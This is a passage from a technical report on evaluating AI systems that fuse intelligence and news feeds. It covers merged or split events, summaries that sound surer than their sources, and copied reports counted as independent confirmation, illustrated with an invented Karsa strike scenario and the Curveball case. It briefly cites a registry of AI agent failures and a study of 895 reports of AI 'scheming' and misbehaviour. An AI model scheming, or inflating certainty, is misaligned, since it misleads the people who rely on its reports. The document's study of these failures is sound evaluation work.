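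A single false link can also join two whole groups, if the software puts reports together whenever a chain of links connects them. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025), which removes duplicate reports from Colombian conflict news, instead requires every article in a group to match every other. In Karsa, the local news item and the hospital's report both describe fires, but under this rule a false link between them would not be enough to put the hospital's report in the depot group. However, the rule also means that one missed match breaks up a correct group. The software could easily fail to match a police log of a blast with a wire report of a possible drone strike, because they have few words in common.

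Better grouping should lead to fewer merged events in the summary, but there is little direct evidence for this. When Lei and Huang gave GPT-4 an event graph, their measure of political polarisation in its summaries fell from 75.9 to 31.8. They scored the summaries only for bias and for overlap with an expert's wording, so their results don't show whether the graph's links prevented merges.

### One incident counted as two

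*GPTKB 2.0* (2026), which describes a database of facts drawn from a language model, distinguishes two opposite errors. Software can conflate different things that share a name, such as Munich the city and *Munich* the film, or fragment one thing that has several names, such as New York City and the Big Apple. In a fusion system, fragmenting makes one attack look like several, so a commander could mistake heavy news coverage for an escalation.

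Duplicate records can greatly inflate a count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, began with 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source and removed 115 duplicates, leaving 487. Keeping the duplicates would have made the count 24% too high.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) removed duplicates from 895 reports of AI misbehaviour, mostly social media posts. Software first grouped posts with similar wording. It then joined groups that named the same AI product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts were similar enough. People checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. According to the paper, the method could both miss duplicates and merge separate incidents. A 60-day window would be risky in a war, when the same weapon may hit the same kind of target every night.

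A correct total is weak evidence of correct grouping. If software splits one incident into two and merges two others, the number of incidents stays the same. The Colombian study chose the cutoff for its matching software so that the overall share of duplicates was close to the share in a hand-labelled sample, but the software could still have made both kinds of error. The study also kept only the most informative article about each event. A fusion system that did this could discard the ministry's denial in Karsa because the wire report was longer.

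For most readers, a merge is probably worse than a split. They can ask whether two similar entries describe the same incident, but a single merged entry gives them no reason to ask. When the software can't determine whether reports match, it should keep them separate and note that they may concern the same event. A merge can be convincing, as in the West Midlands report, where the figure of 5,000 officers in Amsterdam looked like any other detail but probably came from a match in Paris.

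### Three hard cases

A developer can test a system on cases where the usual clues to identity mislead. All the examples here are invented.

One feed reports four dead in a strike on Karsa at 01:10, another reports five dead in a strike at 03:00, and a third reports nine dead overnight. A system that treats these as three separate events counts 18 dead. A system that merges them all describes one strike with a disputed death toll. The correct account describes two strikes within a larger attack that killed nine people.

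Coreference scores can't show that one event is part of another. A test needs a separate question for that, and the question is harder for models. GPT-5.2-Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 80% and 84% on it in Wen and colleagues' cross-document test. *StreamBench*, a test described in *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* (2026), mixes news about several concurrent events and varies the number of articles per event from one to ten. A developer could use the same design with reports of strikes from a single night.

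**A revised casualty count.** The Karsa hospital first reports three people injured in a fire at South Dock and later lowers the figure to two. A system that uses the number to identify the event will report two fires. Guan's CAMS is designed to keep "30 killed" and "47 killed" apart, which is right for matching claims but would be wrong for matching events. A system that ignores numbers could make the opposite mistake if a second fire broke out at the same dock that evening and injured two other people. The developer should test both versions of the story and give credit only if the system gets both right, because a system that always merges reports would pass the first and fail the second.

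With **a transliterated name**, the developer can again use a pair of tests. In one, the feeds spell the same city "Karsa", "Qarsa" and "Kharsa", and the software should group the reports as it would if they all used one spelling. In the other, Qarsa is a different town 40 kilometres away, and reports from there should form their own group. The software can't distinguish these cases by spelling alone, so it needs coordinates, a list of place names or some other detail in the reports.

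### What disagreement between annotators does to a score

Annotators agree fairly well on whether two news reports describe the same event, even when the reports look alike. For *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two annotators labelled 250 pairs of reports from different outlets, published at most a day apart, with similar titles and at least three names in common. They agreed on 225 pairs, 40 of which were about different events, so software that merged reports based on these similarities would have made many false merges.

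In five of the 25 disputed pairs, one annotator thought the reports were independent accounts of one event and the other thought they described two events. In most of the others, one annotator considered the pair unclear. The researchers dropped all 25 from their scoring. This is a common way to get clean labels, but it removes some of the hardest cases, so a system is likely to score higher on the remaining pairs than it would on live feeds.

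Agreement also depends on what the annotators have to decide. Two of Chiang and Lee's annotators agreed 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, on how many people a biography seemed to describe, but only 74% to 85% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. They both labelled only ten biographies per model, so these figures are rough.

Some disagreements come from how an event is defined, so more careful annotators would not remove them. According to Zhukova and colleagues, ECB+ links two mentions only if the event and all its attributes, such as participants, place and time, are the same. Other datasets also link near-identical mentions, which refer to almost but not exactly the same thing. An annotator who applied the ECB+ rule literally could separate the hospital's first count from its correction, while one who accepted near-identity would link them. A small difference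 between two systems may therefore reflect the labelling rules more than their quality.

When the sources don't settle whether reports describe the same incident, an evaluator can calculate the score under each reasonable answer. The Karsa feeds, for example, leave open whether the blast and the depot fire were one incident. The system that put all six items together has a B-cubed F1 of 0.84 if they were, and 0.67 if the blast was separate. Reporting both scores shows a buyer how much the result depends on that unresolved question.

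## When the summary sounds surer than its sources

A system can group the Karsa reports correctly, cite the right item and still turn the wire service's "possible drone strike" into "a drone strike". The size of this certainty inflation is how much more certain the summary sounds than its source.

### Doubt about the event, the evidence and the source

Two estimates can give the same probability but rest on evidence of different quality. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can be very confident that the next toss has a 50% chance of heads. An analyst with one blurred photograph of Karsa might also put the chance of a drone strike at 50%, but a second photograph could move that figure to 5% or 95%. A source's reliability is a separate matter, because a police force that is usually right can pass on a bad report, and a habitual liar can tell the truth.

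The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, addresses this in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement, but forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that a drone strike is likely" breaks this rule, and a reader could easily take it to mean that a strike is unlikely. A separate standard covers the quality of sources, including their access, motives and possible bias.

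The rule stems from the failed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, the estimate used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require reviews of how well agencies express uncertainty.

NATO forces use a letter to rate the source and a number to rate the information.

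| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Converting the letters to a scale from one to six would be a mistake, because the worst grade is E, which goes to proven liars. A source that nobody has used before gets an F, even if it is excellent.

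The code also doesn't record how firmly the source made its claim. Suppose an analyst rates the Karsa wire report B2, where the 2 stands for "probably true". That could mean that a drone strike probably happened, or that the wire service is probably right to call one possible. A fusion system should therefore store the source's own wording next to the rating.

### What "possible" means

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent's answer of about 65% startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

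Kent proposed five phrases with fixed odds, such as "probable" for 75%, give or take about 12 points. He wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban modifiers such as "serious". Some colleagues thought this gave language a false precision, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Directive 203 now has a similar scale with seven bands.

| Terms in Directive 203 | Probability |
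|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Possible" isn't on the scale, although feeds use it constantly, and people interpret it less consistently than any other common expression. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to convert eleven expressions into numbers and compared the answers with a synthesis of 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but their average for "possible" was about 51%, compared with about 37% for people. Few people actually interpret the word as 37%, because some take it to mean almost no chance and others about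 50%.

Different professions also use the same words of probability differently. Kent found that aerial photograph interpreters called a building's function "possible" when it was more likely than any alternative they had considered, which was close to what he meant by "probable". A CIA survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

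An official scale does not fix what words mean if writers ignore it. One practitioner, writing in The Cipher Brief, calls the Directive 203 scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and thinks analysts seldom consult it. The writer also describes an event as "likely, and more than probable", although the directive treats "likely" and "probable" as equivalent. A developer should therefore ask the people who produce each feed what they mean by their terms, and keep a separate dictionary for each feed where the answers differ.

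### How models change certainty

Much of the evidence that models overstate their sources comes from summaries of scientific research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for conclusions that were broader than the original, such as ones that applied a result to all patients instead of those in the trial, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts.

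For 100 medical articles, the researchers also had expert summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which exaggerates the difference, because odds are not probabilities. For instance, if 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries had one, a little over twice the experts' rate.

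The ten models tested, all now old, varied widely. Broad conclusions appeared in 20% of the medical abstracts and in 89% of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries of them, whereas summaries from three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. The study measured breadth rather than certainty, and many of the overly broad claims still contained "may" or "suggests". A check for missing hedges would not catch a comparable mistake by a fusion system, such as turning "Two of this week's five strikes used drones" into "The attackers use drones".

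*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how models change the certainty of sentences they rewrite. Five models paraphrased sentences from research papers and radiology reports. They also rewrote the research sentences as news and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then judged which text in each pair was more certain, without being told which was the original. The models changed the certainty of 12.5% to 75.3% of sentences, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised it more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often.

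News stories written by people about the same scientific findings also differed from the original in certainty, in 23.9% of cases, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models' news versions. The comparison is rough because the journalists had more context and different aims.

Bigger models made fewer of these changes in some families but not in others. Developers also can't assume that every model inflates certainty. When GPT-5.4 rewrote findings as news, it changed the certainty of 46.1% of them, raising it in 15.1% and lowering it in about twice as many.

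Rewriting a text several times can inflate its certainty further. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first rewrite. A fusion system may rewrite a report when translating it, extracting claims and drafting the account. In the ship case, the analyst ran the chatbot's finding through AI again to format it.

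*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested longer documents, which are closer to what a fusion system handles. Software marked 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia" in 1,200 clinical documents. Three models then summarised each document for clinicians or simplified it for patients. They left out between 45% and 67% of the marked conditions. Of those they kept, 38% to 45% lost their qualifying words and were stated as definite, while 1% to 2% became more hedged.

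These figures combine two kinds of error, one more serious than the other. A summary that drops "possible" overstates how certain a finding is, while one that drops "no" reverses its meaning. About a third of the marked phrases were denials such as "no pneumonia".

Belem and colleagues tested whole radiology reports and found changes in only 2% to 5% of sentences, a lower rate than Du and colleagues found. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Belem and colleagues counted every sentence they could match to the original, including those with no hedge to lose, whereas Du and colleagues counted only marked phrases. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure, so a buyer should ask for the error rate among statements that were hedged in the source.

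Telling a model to be accurate may not help. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Instructions that mention certainty work better. When Du and colleagues told models to keep hedged statements hedged, the share of retained conditions with the right level of certainty rose from 43–46% to 56–63% in the clinical summaries. In Belem and colleagues' test, a similar instruction made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but certainty still changed in around 40% of sentences.

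Results differ on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Setting it to zero made broad conclusions less common in Peters and Chin-Yee's study but made changes in certainty more common in Belem and colleagues'. Developers will have to test the setting on their own systems.

These texts all come from science and medicine, and intelligence reports could give different results. Informal feeds may be especially likely to lose their hedges when summarized. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos and found that compression mainly removed conversational hedges and tended to leave formal ones. A system that does the same could keep a ministry's "cannot be ruled out" but drop the question mark from a social media post that reads "drone?".

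Some hedges may disappear before the fusion system receives a report. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, although it could not show that the models were responsible. If a news outlet's software has removed the word "possible" from a story, a summary can be faithful to the story and still be overconfident.

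### Scoring each shift

To measure certainty inflation, a developer can match each statement in the summary to the source statement about the same event and assign both a probability range. A flat assertion gets 100% and a flat denial gets 0%. Hedged statements get the range from the feed's own dictionary, or from Directive 203 if the writers follow it. Then:

Shift = midpoint of the summary's range − midpoint of the source's range

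Upward score = sum of the upward shifts ÷ number of matched statements

Downward score = sum of the downward shifts, ignoring the minus sign ÷ number of matched statements

"Possible" needs a wide range, such as 1–55%, to cover both of the common human readings. Its midpoint is 28%. Here is an invented summary of three of the Karsa items:

| Source | Summary | Source midpoint | Summary midpoint | Shift |
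|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police logged a blast at North Depot | "There was possibly a blast at North Depot" | 100% | 28% | −72 |
| A wire service reported a possible drone strike | "There was a drone strike" | 28% | 100% | +72 |
| A hospital reported three people injured at South Dock | "Three people were injured at South Dock" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The separate scores are 24 points upward and 24 points downward, but the average shift is zero, so a developer who looked only at the average would think the summary was perfect. This matters in practice because Belem and colleagues' instruction to preserve certainty balanced the upward and downward errors without removing most of them.

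The size of the drone error depends on the range chosen for "possible". It is 72 points with the range in the table, 63 with the average human reading and 49 with the average model reading. All three are large, so the conclusion does not depend on the choice. For smaller changes, the choice can reverse the direction of the shift. If "unlikely" becomes "possible", the shift is about 5 points downward with the range in the table but 18 points upward with the models' average. An evaluator should set aside any shift whose direction depends on how one reads a word.

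When several sources report the same event, the evaluator can compare an unattributed statement in the summary with the most confident source. If the statement is more certain than that source, the difference is inflation whichever source the reader trusts. Several independent reports can justify more certainty than any one of them expresses, though copies of a single rumour cannot. If the system draws a more certain conclusion from independent reports, it should label that conclusion as its own judgement, as Directive 203 requires of analysts.

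Most developers will want an LLM judge to assign the ranges. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes ready-made questions for a judge, such as whether the summary omits hedges or presents speculation as fact. The answers can identify a faulty sentence but don't measure how much its certainty differs from the source's.

A judge may also misread the hedges. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort phrases into their five levels, it was right 78.4% of the time and did worst on "possible". Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when they believed the statement it qualified. During a drone campaign, a judge might therefore read "possible drone strike" as more likely than the wire service meant, and underestimate how much the summary inflated the certainty.

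Human labels are not a firm standard either. Belem and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other at a level of only about 0.25, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts correlated with the annotators' consensus at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average annotator. These results are a reason to use several annotators for each statement, and to trust a judge's average over many summaries more than its verdict on one.

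### If the system hedged everything

A system could cut its upward score to zero by adding "possibly" to every sentence, but a commander could then not tell a blast logged by police from a rumour on social media. Kent warned that a reader who sees many trivial "possibles" may overlook the one that calls for a contingency plan. Directive 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong.

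The downward score is one answer to this objection. A summary loses 72 points for adding "possibly" to the police log's account, just as it does for removing "possible" from the wire report's. The evaluator needs only the feeds to calculate the downward score.

When a system gives its own probabilities, another answer is to check whether they are calibrated. Events that it rates at 70% should turn out to be real about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. Calibration penalises some needless hedging, but not all of it. Suppose police log ten blasts, nine of them real, and social media carries ten rumours of blasts, one of them real. A system that gives all twenty reports a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, because ten of the twenty are real, but its probabilities don't help the reader identify which ones.

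The Brier score solves this problem. For each report, the evaluator subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the stated probability and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better.

| Probability for police logs | Probability for rumours | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0% | No | 0.10 |
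| 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 100% | 100% | No | 0.50 |

Hedging everything scores much worse than giving the right probabilities, and stating every report as fact scores worst of all. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a system gets its best expected score by stating the probability it estimates. But the score measures factual truth, so an evaluator can calculate it only for events whose outcome is known. It also doesn't determine whether a 10% chance of an attack is high enough to act on, which depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

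Models' stated probabilities are often unreliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to test 15 models on 200 questions. Two beat the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated random guesser. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. A developer therefore has to test calibration directly and repeat the test when the model changes.

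Even imperfect probabilities can help set priorities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems and estimate its chance of resolving each one before trying 87 of them. When a problem it resolved was paired with one it didn't, the resolved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. A fusion system with a similar ability could send its least certain statements to a human reviewer first. As *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out, a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes.

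A summary should still keep the source's hedge, however confident the model is in its reading. If a wire service reports a "possible drone strike", the summary should say "possible" even if the model is 99% confident that it has understood the report correctly.

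## When many reports repeat a single source

Several matching reports are stronger evidence if the people behind them found out separately. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1%, and each of four outlets is three times as likely to report an attack if it happened as if it didn't. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and each independent report multiplies the odds by three. Four independent reports bring them to 81 to 99, a probability of 45%. If three of the outlets copied the first, their reports add no evidence, so the odds are only 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%.

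The second case is circular reporting, in which several reports look independent but come from one origin. Many real cases fall somewhere between the two, because an outlet that rewrites a wire story may also phone the fire brigade. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, discusses a formula for partial dependence:

Equivalent independent reports = *n* ÷ (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of reports and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, four reports are worth 1.6 independent ones, and the probability of an attack is about 5.5%. At that correlation, the reports will never be worth more than two independent ones, however many outlets repeat the story. The formula is exact only in a simple statistical model where all errors are equally large and equally correlated, so it is a rough guide for news.

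Bara also tested software that treats such reports as independent. A language model read synthetic documents and reported estimates, which the software combined. With one report, the software's range of likely values contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same evidence, the range was so narrow that it contained the true value only 26% of the time.

### Tracing the Karsa reports

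Three of the Karsa items are linked. A local news story reported a depot fire (B), a social media post repeated the story and added "drone?" (C), and a wire report of a "possible drone strike" cited local media (D).

For the fire, B and C have one origin, the local news. Item B doesn't mention a drone, so neither the post nor the wire service can have got that claim from it. The wire service may have taken it from the post, or from a local outlet that the system doesn't follow. The drone story therefore has one or two origins, and one of them is a stranger's post that only raised the drone as a question. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, likewise define independence separately for each claim, since two articles can share a source for one fact but not for another.

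Now suppose a summary includes the sentence "Multiple sources confirm a depot fire" and cites items B and C. Both items report the fire as fact, so both citations pass. The sentence still misleads, because a reader will think that two people saw the fire. A checker that compares claims with documents one at a time can't catch this, because the error concerns how the documents are related.

An evaluator can measure it directly:

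Origin inflation = independent origins the summary claims − independent origins that exist

*GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction to score language models that have to count their sources. When the summary is in prose, the evaluator also needs a rule for vague wording, such as counting "multiple" as at least two. If the summary uses the word "confirm", the evaluator counts only the origins that confirm the event.

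| Statement | Origins claimed | Origins that exist | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiple sources confirm a depot fire" | At least 2 | 1 | At least 1 |
| "Multiple sources confirm a drone strike" | At least 2 | 0 | At least 2 |
| "Two independent sources raised a possible drone strike" | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| "Police logged a blast" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third row needs a range because the feeds don't show where the wire service got its story. Summaries can also undercount origins, for example by treating a hospital and a police log as one source. The evaluator should total overcounts and undercounts separately, as with shifts in certainty.

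### Almost 100 reports from one man

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The official inquiry, the WMD Commission, found in its 2005 *Case Study* that this judgement rested largely on reports of mobile production plants, which came almost entirely from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and shared the results with the Defense HUMINT Service, part of the American military's intelligence agency. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 reports from him without trying to establish whether he was truthful. He had made the story up, and the CIA withdrew his reporting in May 2004.

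The commission also criticised the President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles. It found that "a daily drumbeat of reports on the same topic" seems to confirm a story even when every report has the same source.

The agencies thought that three other people had corroborated Curveball, with one report each. One took back his statements in October 2003. Another came to the agencies through an Iraqi exile group. Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The public version of the inquiry says little about the third. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that the engineer's account "has been corroborated by other sources", as quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*

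Measuring origin inflation would have revealed only part of this failure. It would have reduced the almost 100 reports to one origin, which might have made the "high confidence" harder to defend. But the inquiry does not say that the other three sources copied Curveball, so a correct count could still have reached four. An evaluator also has to remove discredited sources, and a fusion system has to remove every statement that depended on them.

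After the invasion, the CIA presented two captured trailers as probable weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs and identified components like those he had described. A careless summary could have listed Curveball and the trailers as two sources that confirmed each other, even though his earlier reports had influenced how the agencies interpreted the trailers. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen.

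### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

Truth discovery is the study of how to work out which of several conflicting statements is right when the sources vary in quality. In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) describe a method they first published in 2009 that also estimates which sources copy from others. It treats shared mistakes as evidence of copying, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful sources will often agree on the right answer but seldom make the same mistake independently.

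Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the shares of answers that two sources get right, and *n* the number of possible wrong answers. If the sources are independent:

P(same right answer) = *A*₁*A*₂

P(same wrong answer) = (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂) ÷ *n*

If the second source copies a share *c* of its answers from the first:

P(same right answer) = *cA*₁ + (1 − *c*)*A*₁*A*₂

P(same wrong answer) = *c*(1 − *A*₁) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂) ÷ *n*

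Here are the results for two sources that are each right 80% of the time, with ten possible wrong answers and a copier that copies 80% of its answers:

| Answers from the two sources | If independent | If one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is as strong a sign of copying as about twenty shared right answers. If two feeds misspell a victim's name the same way, they probably share a source for that story.

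The method then reduces each source's vote to the probability that it reached its answer independently. If there is a 90% chance that one outlet copies another, and copiers copy 80% of their answers, the copier's vote counts for 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The software can only identify shared mistakes once it has determined which answers are wrong, but it uses the votes to determine that. It therefore starts with a guess and alternates between weighting the votes and judging the answers until the results settle.

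Dong and colleagues tried this on 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 of the books. A simple majority vote was right for 71% of them. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also considering each shop's accuracy and the similarity between answers raised it to 89%. A vote among only the ten shops that others copied most was right for 58%. Fusion systems that treat widespread coverage as a sign of importance or truth could make the same mistake.

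Feeds have much less in common to compare during a breaking crisis. The bookshop analysis looked for copying only between shops with at least ten books in common, but two feeds may share only three or four facts about a new attack, and nobody yet knows which are wrong. A developer could instead use months of ordinary news to estimate which outlets copy from which. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes later methods that handle changing information and chains of copying. However, if an outlet copies only accurate stories, there are no shared mistakes to reveal the copying.

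### Similar text and recorded origins

Copied wording is easier to detect. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The researchers examined 150 of the linked pairs and found that 52 were the same news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, and 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages. The true rate of copying may be higher, because the sample often contained only one article from a copied pair.

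Software that compares wording fails to link a story to its original when a language model has rewritten it. In one study, such software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of 600 rewrites by three models. The researchers therefore also measured how many of the names, numbers and quotations in the later article were absent from the earlier one. This test caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

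But it caught only 17% of the ordinary articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own. It also can't distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied", since both contain the same names.

In a provenance graph, each report is a point with an arrow to every source it used. Software follows the arrows back to count a claim's origins instead of guessing them. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that credits corroboration only when the chains behind two statements have no link in common. In tests, the system correctly gave no credit to two chains that shared an upstream source. However, the graph depends on reports identifying their sources. When the wire service cites only "local media", the software can't link its report to a particular outlet.

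Sensor networks have a similar problem. One radar station can send its estimate to another, which combines it with its own and sends the result back. If the first station treats this as new evidence, it counts its own measurement twice. A technique called covariance intersection prevents false confidence when nobody knows how two estimates are related. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are their variances (a measure of error), the two rules for combining them are:

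Independent estimates: 1/*P* = 1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₂

Covariance intersection: 1/*P* = *w*/*P*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*P*₂, where *w* is between 0 and 1

Suppose two stations each locate a drone with a typical error of 100 metres. Treating their errors as independent reduces the combined error estimate to 71 metres, while covariance intersection leaves it at 100. For the four outlets, the equivalent would be counting only one report, which puts the chance of an attack at 3%. This avoids counting copied reports as extra evidence, but if the reports were independent, the right figure would be 45%, and the low estimate could delay a warning. Written reports also rarely come with a variance, so the technique suits sensor readings better than news.

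### When nobody can see the origin

Bara proves that no method can always tell copies from independent reports by reading them. Two witnesses may describe an explosion in the same words, and one witness's account may reach the system in two very different versions. In an experiment with duplicate-removing software, the average number of groups the software found changed by 1.4 when the wording of the reports changed, but by only 0.04 when the number of real origins changed fourfold, so the count mainly reflected style.

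Secrecy makes this worse. Even James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, told the inquiry he did not know Curveball was the main source for the biological weapons assessments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

Agencies could show which reports share a source without naming it. The labels that Liu and colleagues attach to groups of records show only which records belong together. An agency could similarly attach a random code to each source, so that a fusion system could detect that 100 reports had the same code. This would fail if two agencies unknowingly used the same informant and gave him different codes. A code could also help an enemy identify him by linking everything he had reported. Where agencies can't use codes, the summary should state that the reports' independence can't be established.

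### How language models weigh repetition

A fusion system's language model may receive many copies of a story and treat them as confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* tested this with 80 false claims about invented people, attributed to invented outlets. The researchers asked four models whether each claim was true and recorded how often they accepted it.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that all reprint one story |
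|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

A model that counted sources properly would give similar results for one report and for three copies with the note, but none of the models did. Llama and phi4 largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that had one, including true claims, although it had accepted most claims based on a single report. It apparently treated the note as a warning. In a fusion system, this could suppress a genuine report merely because other outlets had reprinted it.

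Repetition can also lead a model to prefer a less authoritative source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 downloadable models pairs of tables with conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. The models generally preferred a government source to a social media user. When the researchers showed the user's table twice, all 13 preferred the user's version, although the repeat added no source. When they instead listed two users above a single copy of the table, the models still preferred the government's version. Repeated text therefore influenced the models more than the number of sources did.

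In Karsa, a model could favour a rumour that appears twice in the input over a ministry's denial. Instructing models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore the preference they had without repetition. Further training one small model and instructing it to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

GraphEcho separates the number of origins from the number of routes a model follows to reach them. Wang and colleagues showed models five routes to evidence for a fictional claim. In one version all five led to a single study, and in the other to five studies with the same wording. In the first version, Qwen3-8B counted five origins instead of one, while Qwen3-4B counted none. GPT-5-mini was almost always right.

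Correct counting did not guarantee good judgement. In another test, the models explored on their own a network of evidence that contained one study for a claim and one against it, so the right verdict was "mixed". When the researchers added four more routes to the supporting study, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 62 percentage points, while Qwen3-8B's rose by 30. Developers therefore can't assume that repetition affects every model the same way.

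Even the way software divides a document can change how much it influences a model's answer. Liu and colleagues took 160 words from a single source and presented them to four small models either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the relative probability of the answer the text favoured by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. Fusion systems often cut long reports into pieces before giving them to a model, so a long report from one ministry could outweigh short ones from several witnesses.

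Most of these models are small, and all are well behind the best now available, so the rates are only a rough guide.

### Planted stories

An adversary who places the same false story with several outlets makes their errors correlated by design. Return to the four outlets, and suppose that each has a 30% chance of reporting a real attack and a 10% chance of reporting one that didn't happen. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that someone has planted an attack story with all four, whether or not an attack took place. The four reports are then only about 1.8 times as likely after a real attack as without one:

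(0.99 × 0.3⁴ + 0.01) ÷ (0.99 × 0.1⁴ + 0.01) ≈ 1.8

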